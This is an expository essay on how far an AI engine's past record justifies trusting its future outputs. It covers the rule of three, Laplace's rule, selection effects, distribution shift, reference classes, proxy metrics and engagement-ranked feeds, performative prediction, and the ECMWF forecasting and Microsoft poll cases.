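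One early reader of the story asked why it should matter who is living such a good life, so long as somebody is. Scott asked in reply whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and then lived roughly the life she would have lived, only better. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”*, a later essay, defends the earring, arguing that anything that can reproduce a person's behaviour, memories, goals and values must contain a very faithful model of her, and that such a model is her in most of the ways that matter. When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the earring makes more effective decisions towards the wearer's goals than she would have made, which is different from being her.

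Other readers complained that the wasted brains make the story too easy, and they have a point. Without that detail, the case against the earring depends on whether people care only about results. Someone who wants a good film tonight probably does, and she loses nothing by taking an engine's suggestion. But if she wants to become a good judge of films, she cares about more than the result, and no adviser can do the learning for her. One reader compared the earring to a guide that gives away a video game's solutions. A newspaper's editors may also lose something by relying on an engine if part of their job is to have a view of what deserves attention.

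Whether people lose skills by leaving work to machines is an empirical question, but the story shows why an engine's own record could not answer it. The record measures the engine's outputs, and the loss would be in the people who had stopped producing their own. One of the first readers to comment proposed, as a compromise, wearing the earring for a day or two each week and taking it off for a month if it ever gave advice for which he could see no plausible rationale. A newspaper could similarly have its editors make one page a week without the engine. If the engine is better than they are, that page will be slightly worse, but the newspaper will still have people who can judge the other pages.

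## How much a past record proves about the next output

The third premise of the argument from the record is the prediction that an engine that has been reliable will stay reliable. A record supports some such predictions much better than others. The engine that wrote 1,000 notes, 950 of them accurate, very probably has a true accuracy between 93 and 96 percent, if its future notes resemble its past ones. That is precise enough for most purposes. But if none of the 1,000 notes libelled anyone, the record is much weaker evidence about how often the engine will libel someone, because it contains no cases to count.

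### What a clean record rules out

Assume that each output has the same unknown probability p of doing harm, whatever happened with the others. The chance that n outputs in a row are all harmless is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows, so a long clean run makes a large p hard to believe. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would give the observed run a chance below 5 percent. The borderline value satisfies

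(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful outputs a day at that rate, if the engine publishes a million a day |
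|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

An engine with 1,000 clean suggestions may be harmless, since 0.3 percent is only the upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs. One harmful output among n suggestions raises the bound to about 4.7/n by similar reasoning, which is still only 0.47 percent for 1,000 suggestions.

A suggestion counts as a clean trial only if somebody checked it. An engine that publishes a million suggestions a day produces the three million needed for the last row of the table in three days, but checking them at one a minute would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Waiting for complaints takes less work, but the absence of complaints is weaker evidence. If readers report only one harmful suggestion in ten, a run of n suggestions without a complaint puts an upper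 bound of 3/n on the rate of reported harm, and therefore 30/n on the rate of harm.

### The chance of another clean run

The rule of three does not give the probability that the next run will also be clean. To calculate that, one has to start with some belief about the engine's success rate s and revise it in the light of the record. The simplest starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every value of s between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the revised distribution has density (n + 1)sⁿ, which is concentrated near 1. The chance that the next m outputs all succeed is the average of sᵐ over this distribution:

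∫₀¹ (n + 1) sⁿ sᵐ ds = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After n harmless suggestions, the chance that the next one is also harmless is (n + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. The chance that the next n are all harmless is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half when n is large. An engine with a record of 1,000 harmless suggestions therefore has a 99.9 percent chance that its next one is harmless and about a 50 percent chance that its next 1,000 all are. If it makes a million suggestions tomorrow, the chance that all of them are harmless is about one in 1,000.

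Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, obtained the same result for programs that run continuously. They studied software whose failure could kill people, such as an airliner's flight controls, for which regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If an assessor starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. To give it an even chance of running for another billion hours, the assessor would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

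Few publishers need anything close to that reliability, but the same proportion holds on a smaller scale. If a newspaper knows nothing about an engine except its record, it needs about a year without a libel to have an even chance of another year without one.

A uniform prior is arguably too pessimistic. It treats an engine as equally likely to fail more than half the time as less, which is hard to believe of a product that passed its developers' own tests. The choice of prior also has a large effect on the result. Suppose an editor gives even odds that the engine is incapable of libel and spreads the other half of her belief uniformly. After 1,000 clean notes, she should put the chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean at about 99.95 percent, compared with 50 percent under the uniform prior alone. The record is the same in both calculations, so the extra confidence comes entirely from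 the prior.

Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an assessor wants a system to have a median time to failure of a million hours, meaning even odds of running that long without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. She can conclude that it does only if she more or less believed it before the test, and she would need a good reason for that belief. Somebody might be able to prove that a very short program cannot go wrong in a particular way. It is hard to see what could justify the same belief about an opaque engine that composes free text.

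Later researchers developed a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the part of her prior belief that she can defend, and the method assumes the worst about the rest. For example, an editor may have grounds for even odds that an engine does harm at most once in 10,000 outputs, and want to be confident that it does harm at most once in 1,000. The least favourable prior that fits her belief puts half the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and the other half just above one in 1,000. After 1,000 clean outputs, her confidence is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), or 71 percent. After 3,000, it is 94 percent. These figures are useful, but they still depend on the even odds she started with.

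The method also depends on how much detail the record contains. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should abandon a planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. They show that even deliberately cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A publisher's log that marks every bad output "rejected" has the same defect, because it does not distinguish dull outputs from defamatory ones.

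In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper. They stand by its basic message but deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. Faster computers have made it feasible to simulate far more tests, but it is then uncertain whether the testing equipment, and whatever decides which results are correct, can be trusted. Someone who has a second AI model check three million of an engine's outputs faces this problem. If the checker misses half of the harmful ones, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs doubles, and if it shares the engine's blind spots, it may miss nearly all of them.

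### The best of a hundred engines

A record also looks better than it should if someone chose the engine because of it. If 100 engines with no skill each make 100 predictions that have an even chance of being right, their scores will average about 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5. Each engine has about a 1 percent chance of scoring 62 or more, so the best of the 100 will typically score about 62. Someone who saw only that engine's record might conclude that it had skill, because a guesser has about one chance in 100 of doing so well, but it will score about 50 on its next 100 predictions.

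The top score is still inflated when engines differ in skill. If their true success rates are spread around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, skill and luck contribute equally to the differences in score. The best of 100 engines will score about 68 percent, and its true rate will be about 59 percent. Choosing it is still sensible, but users should expect future results to match its true rate.

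Selection can make a clean record misleading. If 100 engines each cause harm in 0.3 percent of cases, about five will get through 1,000 outputs without causing harm. A company that shows a customer one of these five can truthfully claim 1,000 clean trials.

A track record can overstate how good an engine is even when nobody is dishonest. Amazon's forecasting team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders, and the more formulas a team tries on the same year, the more luck the best result is likely to contain. The buyer or the company can correct for this by scoring the chosen engine again on cases that weren't used to choose it. If that is impossible, the buyer at least needs to know how many engines or versions the company tried.

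### New subjects, repeated faults and updates

All these calculations assume that new cases resemble old ones, that errors are independent and that the system has not changed. Any of these assumptions can fail while the record still looks excellent.

An engine that writes a line of text to accompany each news article might do harm once in 100,000 articles on ordinary subjects but once in 100 articles about a death. If deaths make up one article in 1,000, its overall harm rate is about two in 100,000. If a ferry sinks and one article in five that day is about a death, the harm rate rises to about two in 1,000, a hundred times the usual rate, even though the engine hasn't changed. This is distribution shift, a change between the cases a system was evaluated on and the cases it now handles.

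The harm was hard to predict from the record because few of the articles in it concerned deaths. Only about one in 1,000 randomly chosen articles would. By the rule of three, showing with about 95 percent confidence that the harm rate on such articles is at most 1 percent requires 300 trials on them without harm. An assessor would have to check about 300,000 random articles to find that many, but could instead select 300 reports of deaths directly.

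Trials are not independent when the same fault repeats across them. Suppose an engine writes 1,000 summaries, each appears to 1,000 readers, and no harm comes to light. Everyone who opens a given summary sees the same text, so its readers count as one trial of the engine. The bound on the failure rate is therefore three in 1,000, rather than the three in a million that counting every reader would give. A bad summary would also reach all of its readers, so on a service that sends a single output to millions of people, one fault can do as much damage as millions of separate ones.

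Failures can also cluster across outputs, for instance if an engine misreads the dates in every article from one news agency. Statisticians can allow for some of this clustering. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a program's chance of failing immediately after a failure can differ from its overall chance of failing. But such a model requires some belief about how strongly failures cluster, and a record with no failures is poor evidence about that.

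An update also limits what a past record proves, because the updated engine is partly new and has to qualify again. If last month's version produced a million clean outputs and this month's has produced 500, this month's version has had only 500 trials. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault may introduce another, with no limit to how much worse the new one might be. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the repair. They also report that in some large systems, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

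Successful repairs bring diminishing returns. In the test data for one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold while the total running time grew nearly twelvefold. Faults that often cause errors show up early, so programmers remove them first, and the remaining faults rarely cause errors. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

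Promoting an engine can also change the system, even if its weights stay the same. While an editor approves each item, the published record reflects both the engine's choices and hers. If the engine then publishes without her approval, the record was produced with a check that has since been removed. Logging her rejections helps, but she cannot observe how the rejected items would have affected readers. Salako and Muhammad describe the equivalent problem with a car that brakes. A safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, using a model that may be wrong.

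### Which past cases are similar enough

The assumption that new cases resemble old ones is the hardest of these to check, because any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others. The logician John Venn illustrated the problem in 1866 with John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption. To estimate whether Smith will live to 61, we could use the survival rate for Englishmen of 50 or the rate for people with consumption, and the two will differ. Each group is a reference class, a set of past cases that someone considers similar enough to the next one to count as evidence about it.

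Hans Reichenbach, a 20th-century philosopher of science, recommended estimating the probability of a single case from the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is difficult to apply, for example, to a recently updated engine whose next note is about a medicine.

| Reference class | Accurate notes | True accuracy compatible with the record (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 950 of 1,000 | 93% to 96% |
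| Notes about medicines | 26 of 40 | 48% to 79% |
| Notes about medicines since the update | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |

As the class of past recommendations gets narrower, its cases become more relevant to the new one, but there are fewer of them. The narrowest class has so few that its record is consistent with almost any success rate. Statisticians often compromise by moving the estimate for a small class towards the figure for a larger one. How far to move it depends on how similar the classes are, so they still have to judge which past cases are relevant to the new recommendation.

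Littlewood and Strigini considered whether to trust a new program because its makers' earlier programs had worked. They asked whether, and how closely, a system that lands an aircraft automatically resembles one that carries out the pilot's commands electronically. Engineers would need a convincing measure of similarity to answer this, and none existed. Even if the programs were perfectly comparable, Laplace's formula gives a developer with five successes out of five only a 6/7 chance, or 86 percent, of succeeding with the next.

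Unrecorded features add to the difficulty when the cases are people. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, discuss a system that predicts how long a job applicant will stay with an employer. The applicant may look just like past employees in the data but differ from them in circumstances that matter. Mukundan et al. add that developers often test a system by randomly splitting one set of data into training and testing parts. If the data contain a misleading clue, both parts will contain it, and the system can pass the test by using it. The random split makes the test cases similar to the training cases, but both may still differ from the cases the system will meet in use.

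No amount of data can settle by itself which cases are similar, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). To adapt his example, we can call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, those first examined after 2030 will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, those will be blue. The evidence so far fits both predictions, and examining another million emeralds before 2030 would not help to choose between them.

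The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition contains a date. Goodman answered that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", covering things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green". Goodman's own solution was that people should project terms with a longer history of use in predictions, which he called entrenched. This explains why people prefer "green", but less clearly why they are right to. Others appeal to natural kinds or to causes, such as the chemistry that makes emeralds green regardless of when anyone examines them.

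Engines often have hidden cutoff dates. One trained on text written up to last June may name every mayor correctly until the next elections, then keep naming those who lost. Until then, its record fits "names the mayor correctly" and "names last June's mayor" equally well. An assessor can predict that these descriptions will diverge only if she knows, besides the record, when the training data end and when the elections are. Durán made a similar point about the network that sorted photographs of faces, whose high score had no support from criminology.

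### Machine-learned weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is close to the best case for relying on a track record. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two global forecasting systems side by side. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates the weather from the laws of physics. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) learned to predict it from decades of past weather. AIFS has been fully operational since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

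ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that, in forecasts out to 15 days, the AIFS's errors are 5 to 15 percent smaller than the physics-based system's for most of the quantities forecasters care about. For rain, it gives up to one extra day of warning. The AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones substantially better, though it tends to underestimate the storms' strength.

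This record is strong evidence because both systems forecast the same weather, so neither gets easier cases. Each forecast is also scored within about two weeks, and it does not change the weather, whereas a recommendation engine's suggestions influence the clicks later used to score it. But the scoring is not perfectly independent. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, measures temperature errors against ECMWF's own analysis, the centre's best reconstruction of the actual weather, which combines observations with the physics-based model.

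The choice of reference class matters even for weather forecasts. Haiden finds that temperature forecasts made five days ahead have their largest errors in high-latitude continental interiors, and larger errors in North America than in Europe. A global average would therefore understate the error that a farmer in Siberia should expect.

Record-breaking weather is a harder case because, by definition, the past contains nothing quite like it. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared three other machine-learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on extreme events from 2018 to 2020. Swissinfo's *Swiss study finds AI fails to predict extreme weather events* reports that the learned models systematically forecast temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold. According to GeekWeek's *AI nie radzi sobie z ekstremalną pogodą.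 Zaskakujące wyniki badań*, the learned models often did better than the physics-based one in ordinary conditions but became less accurate as the extremes grew.

The study did not test ECMWF's AIFS, so it does not establish that the AIFS has the same weakness, although its underestimation of cyclones is a similar error. The study does show that a model can be more accurate on average but less accurate in the cases where people most need a warning. In those cases, the physics-based model has an advantage that a record of ordinary days could not reveal. The laws of motion and heat apply even to a heatwave unlike any before it, which gives forecasters a reason to treat that heatwave as similar to past cases.

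ECMWF has also had to deal with a break in the record. The AIFS gets its estimate of the current weather from ECMWF's physics-based system, which was due for an upgrade in May 2026. When ECMWF scientists fed experimental data from the new version into the existing AIFS ensemble, which produces many forecasts at once to show the range of possible weather, the forecasts got worse, even though the ensemble model itself had not changed. ECMWF therefore retrained the model on data from the new system and introduced both upgrades together on 12 May 2026.

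The scores for 2025 thus describe earlier versions of both systems. For the switch, ECMWF published comparisons of how the new ensemble performed on the weather of January to March 2026, with inputs from both the old and the new physics-based system, rather than relying on the 2025 scores. ECMWF (2026) also says that the new single-forecast version of the AIFS predicts waves and snow cover better than the upgraded physics-based system, though its announcement gives no figures.

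Although the AIFS had better scores, ECMWF could not simply switch off the physics-based system, because the AIFS depended on it for its starting point. The AIFS's record comes from forecasts made with that input, so it is no evidence of how the AIFS would do without it.

### A poll beside a report of a death

In October 2023 Microsoft's news service republished a Guardian article about a 21-year-old water polo coach who had died at a school in Sydney. An automated system placed a poll beside it asking readers whether they thought the cause of death was murder, accident or suicide. Readers were appalled, and one who thought the newspaper had created the poll wanted the reporter sacked. Anna Bateson, chief executive of Guardian Media Group, complained to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the poll might distress the family and had damaged the newspaper's reputation.

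This failure would hardly have changed an average. If it had been the only offensive poll in 100,000, the system's success rate would have been 99.999 percent. It would not have shown up in participation rates either, since a shocking question may attract more votes than a dull one. Errors in temperature forecasts are mostly of a similar kind, so a small improvement on thousands of days can make up for a few bad ones, but it is much harder to argue that thousands of harmless polls about football make up for this one.

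One could weight each failure by its severity. If an ordinary poll adds one point and this one subtracts a million, the 100,000 polls did far more harm than good. But somebody has to choose the weights, because a record of successes and failures doesn't contain them. The weighted average is also very hard to estimate in advance, because it depends almost entirely on events too rare to appear in most samples. A thousand clean polls would have been consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 percent, 300 times the rate in this example.

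People could have anticipated the problem without understanding the system's weights. Any editor knows that a report of a violent death needs different treatment from a football result, and could have kept polls off such reports or tested the system on a few hundred of them first.

Microsoft said that a poll should not have appeared beside an article of this kind, which suggests a narrow reference class, such as reports of deaths. But it switched off its automated polls on all news articles while it investigated. This was prudent, because until Microsoft knew the cause, it could not tell which other subjects the fault would affect.

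## Whether the score measures what matters

If Microsoft had scored its automated polls by the votes they attracted, the poll about the coach's death could have counted as a success, and an engine trained on that score would have made more polls like it. In such a case, the fourth premise of the argument from the record, that the score measures what matters, would be false.

Most companies score their engines on a proxy, a measurable quantity such as clicks, viewing time or sales that stands in for what they or their readers care about. Researchers can check a proxy by asking readers directly, and several teams have done this on social networks. But a proxy that passes the check may fail it after a company has optimised its engine for that proxy for a year.

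### How a proxy parts from its aim

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A toy example shows how this can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose an article's click score is its usefulness plus the appeal of its headline. These vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One article in 1,000 is bait, with a usefulness of −2 and a headline appeal of 9. The engine publishes the article with the highest score in its catalogue.

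| Articles to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average usefulness of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | −2.0 |

Among ordinary articles, half of the winner's score comes from usefulness, so choosing by clicks works well at first. But a piece of bait beats almost any ordinary article. The chance that a catalogue contains one is about 10 percent with 100 articles and 63 percent with 1,000, and a catalogue of 10,000 is almost certain to contain one. The score improves in every row, so a company that looked only at scores would keep enlarging the catalogue.

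Writers also respond to what an engine rewards, so if bait wins readers, some writers will produce more of it. Once bait makes up one article in 100, even a catalogue of 100 articles has a 63 percent chance of containing some.

People who design recommendation engines have a similar problem with their own measures. Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, reviewed 117 recommendation papers from two major AI conferences. More than 92 percent relied entirely on offline experiments, which test how well an engine predicts past ratings or purchases that researchers have hidden from it. Yet several studies, including one about Netflix, indicate that offline results are a poor guide to how well an algorithm works in practice.

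A shop gains little from predicting a purchase the customer would have made anyway. Suppose 95 percent of shoppers buy bread when a grocer's engine recommends it, and 94 percent buy it when the engine doesn't. For saffron, the figures are 5 percent and 1 percent. The engine has a far better track record with bread, but recommending saffron causes four extra purchases per 100 shoppers, compared with one for bread.

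### What readers click and what they say they want

Social networks mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, replies, shares and time spent looking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compares this measure with what users said they wanted (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus, 2025).

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each one, the top ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether he or she wanted to see more like it.

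Users rated the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move an average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Among political tweets, users rated the ranking's selections 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The selected tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and made users feel worse about their political opponents.

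Other researchers have found larger gaps between engagement and stated preferences. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports on young adults who said they preferred high-quality news sources but whose engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they curated for themselves had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did, so ranking by engagement was worse for these readers than shuffling the posts.

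In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked about values instead of individual posts. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), they surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the content of each user's feeds. X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. People often reply to a post because it annoys them, and the engine counts the reply as interest.

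Stated preferences are also a proxy. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and partisan than Twitter's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per user, so a larger pool might have included some civil tweets from opponents. But the young adults in the later study said they wanted politically diverse news, and their curated feeds exposed them to opposing views about as much as the engagement-maximising feed did.

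People's answers also depend on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), when participants described what they wanted in an interview, they preferred the resulting feed 48 percent of the time and the baseline feed 29 percent. When they specified their preferences through a structured manual process instead, the figures were 33 and 28 percent, which is no clear improvement over the baseline.

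### Experiments on live feeds

An audit of 20 tweets can't show what happens to people who use a different feed for weeks, so researchers have randomly assigned real users to different feeds. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for 2,000 Bluesky users and ran them for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users and toxic posts.

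Other teams used browser extensions to rearrange the feeds that platforms had already produced. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down or up for 1,256 users of X. The experiment lasted ten days, including a three-day baseline at the start. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. They compared the platforms' normal rankings with five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts and reliable news.

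| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on engagement | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to algorithmic | Up 0.14 standard deviations | Political opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no significant change in wellbeing |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic to chronological | Down 0.06, not statistically significant | No significant change in opinions or wellbeing |
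| Brady and colleagues | Engagement ranking instead of chronological | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | Moral outrage and political content up about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | No significant change | Feelings towards the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up | No significant change | Feelings 2.48 degrees colder |
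| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, pooled | Up 0.32 minutes a day on X; down 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit | Hostility between parties down 0.027 standard deviations; slightly fewer positive experiences |

The effects on attitudes are small, and some are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the 2.11-degree warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Still, Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about their opponents without detectably changing how much they used X. If X had judged those feeds only by engagement, it would have had no reason to choose the one that warmed people's feelings over the one that cooled them.

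It is less clear whether users enjoyed the alternatives. After the election, Brady's participants enjoyed Bluesky more with the feed that limited extreme users than with the engagement-ranked one, but Stray and colleagues found a small decline in positive experiences. The rankings and platforms differed, and Bluesky's users lean left, so the results don't contradict each other. But they don't support a general claim that people would be happier with less engaging feeds.

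It is also unclear why use rose on X but fell on the other two platforms. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had promoted so much infuriating content that users found the alternative feeds a relief. If so, X was doing badly even at maximising its own proxy, since a less provocative feed would have kept people there longer.

### The case for engagement

Platforms can reply that engagement also tracks value. People read a feed by choice, so if they spend more time on it, they presumably get something from it. They may also say they want things that make them look good. If a man asks for long reports on pension reform in a survey but reads football gossip every evening, his reading arguably reveals more about his tastes than his answer does. Platforms also have plenty of engagement data, whereas few users fill in surveys.

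Some evidence supports this reply. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own randomised tests, in which people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological feed. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study also rated the engagement ranking's tweets slightly higher overall. They reported feeling a little happier after reading them, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier and more anxious. Stray and colleagues found that positive experiences declined when they altered the platforms' rankings, which also supports the reply.

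But this evidence supports engagement only as a rough guide on average, and the fourth premise needs more than that. The ranking did slightly better than chronological order on tweets in general but worse on political tweets. A publisher that wants to use clicks as its score should therefore compare them with readers' considered ratings separately for each kind of content. It should repeat the comparison after the engine has been maximising clicks for some time, because clicks and ratings may no longer agree.

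The right proxy also depends on whose aims count. When Amazon tested Amabot, sales were close to Amazon's own aim but only a proxy for what its customers wanted. In Jannach and Bauer's example of a booking site, a traveller wants a cheap room near the centre, a hotel chain wants to fill empty rooms, and the site earns commission. An engine could raise commission by promoting expensive hotels, and it would look successful if judged by the commission it earned.

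### How publication changes the score

Even if clicks measured value perfectly, an engine would receive them only for the items it had shown. Suppose an engine estimates that readers will click article A 10 percent of the time and article B 8 percent of the time, so it always shows A. If the true rate for B is 20 percent, the engine will never collect the data that would correct its estimate. After a million visits, its record will confirm its estimate for A, but it will have received only half the clicks it would have received by showing B.

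Placement can also create a difference where none existed. Suppose articles A and B are equally good, and readers click whichever is at the top of the page 10 percent of the time and the one below it 5 percent of the time. On the first morning, A happens to get six clicks and B gets four. The engine puts the more popular article at the top, so after another 10,000 visits A has about 1,006 clicks and B has about 504. If B had happened to get six clicks and A four, B would have looked better by the same margin.

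Over time, recommendations can change what people want. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, which draws on research into music, argues that they shape consumers' preferences as well as reflecting them. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, 11.7 percent of users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users kept following such accounts when they turned the algorithm off, so its effect lasted.

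This may explain why turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions, although the users who had originally chosen each feed may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of users who had switched contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed. Because the algorithm had already changed the chronological feed, a researcher who used that feed as a neutral baseline would underestimate the algorithm's influence.

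An engine that retrains on these responses completes a feedback loop, because its recommendations change the data later used to train or score it. After following the accounts, the user clicks on more similar posts, and the next version counts those clicks as evidence of what the user wanted all along.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave such loops a general mathematical form. A prediction is performative if making it influences the outcome it is about. Let θ stand for a model's settings, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises once people use the model. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

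PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

ℓ(z; θ) is the size of the error on case z for a model with settings θ. The distribution of cases changes with θ, whereas ordinary machine learning treats it as fixed. A model is performatively optimal if no other settings give a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

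The two can differ, as an example adapted from the paper's biased coin shows. A bookshop labels a novel with the percentage of readers it expects to finish the book. Without this forecast, 60 percent would finish it. A forecast of 50 percent has no effect, but each point above that adds 0.4 points to the percentage who finish, because people keep reading a book that others seem to like. The error in the table is the average of (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the reader finishes the book and 0 if not.

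| Forecast | Readers who finish | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 0.232 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.222 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

If the engine starts with a forecast of 60 percent, 64 percent of readers finish. It retrains and forecasts 64 percent, and then 65.6 percent finish. The forecast eventually settles at 66.7 percent, which is performatively stable because it exactly matches the share who finish, so retraining no longer changes it. But a forecast of 100 percent has the smallest squared error, even though it is 20 points too high, because it leads so many people to finish that their behaviour becomes easier to predict. A company that compared forecasts by their squared error in live use would choose 100 percent, and might take the lower error as a sign that the engine understood readers better.

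Stability is weak evidence of quality. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods that search for a stable model arrive at the one with the highest performative risk. Evaluators may also be unable to tell from the data that a model has influenced its own results. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test on the resulting data could distinguish from what really happens.

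Somebody has to find out what happens without a forecast to tell whether it was accurate or made itself come true. The bookshop could hide the forecast from a randomly chosen group of readers, called a holdout. If 60 percent of the holdout finish the novel and 66.7 percent of the other readers do, showing the forecast caused 6.7 percentage points of the result it predicted.

Influence can also make a good system look bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who predict that a patient will develop a condition so that they can prevent it. If they succeed, the prediction turns out to be false, and a simple record of correct predictions would count it as a failure.

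### Correcting for what the engine chose to show

Statisticians can correct for some of the bias that comes from showing only certain items. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, requires the engine to make some choices at random and log the probability of each. The analyst then divides each response by the probability that the engine would show that item on that visit.

Suppose an engine shows item B at random on one visit in ten. Over 1,000 visits it shows B 100 times, and readers click it 20 times. Each of those 100 visits represents ten, because B was equally likely to appear on the other 900, so each click counts as 1/0.1, or ten. The estimated click rate if the engine always showed B is

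(20/0.1) / 1,000 = 20%

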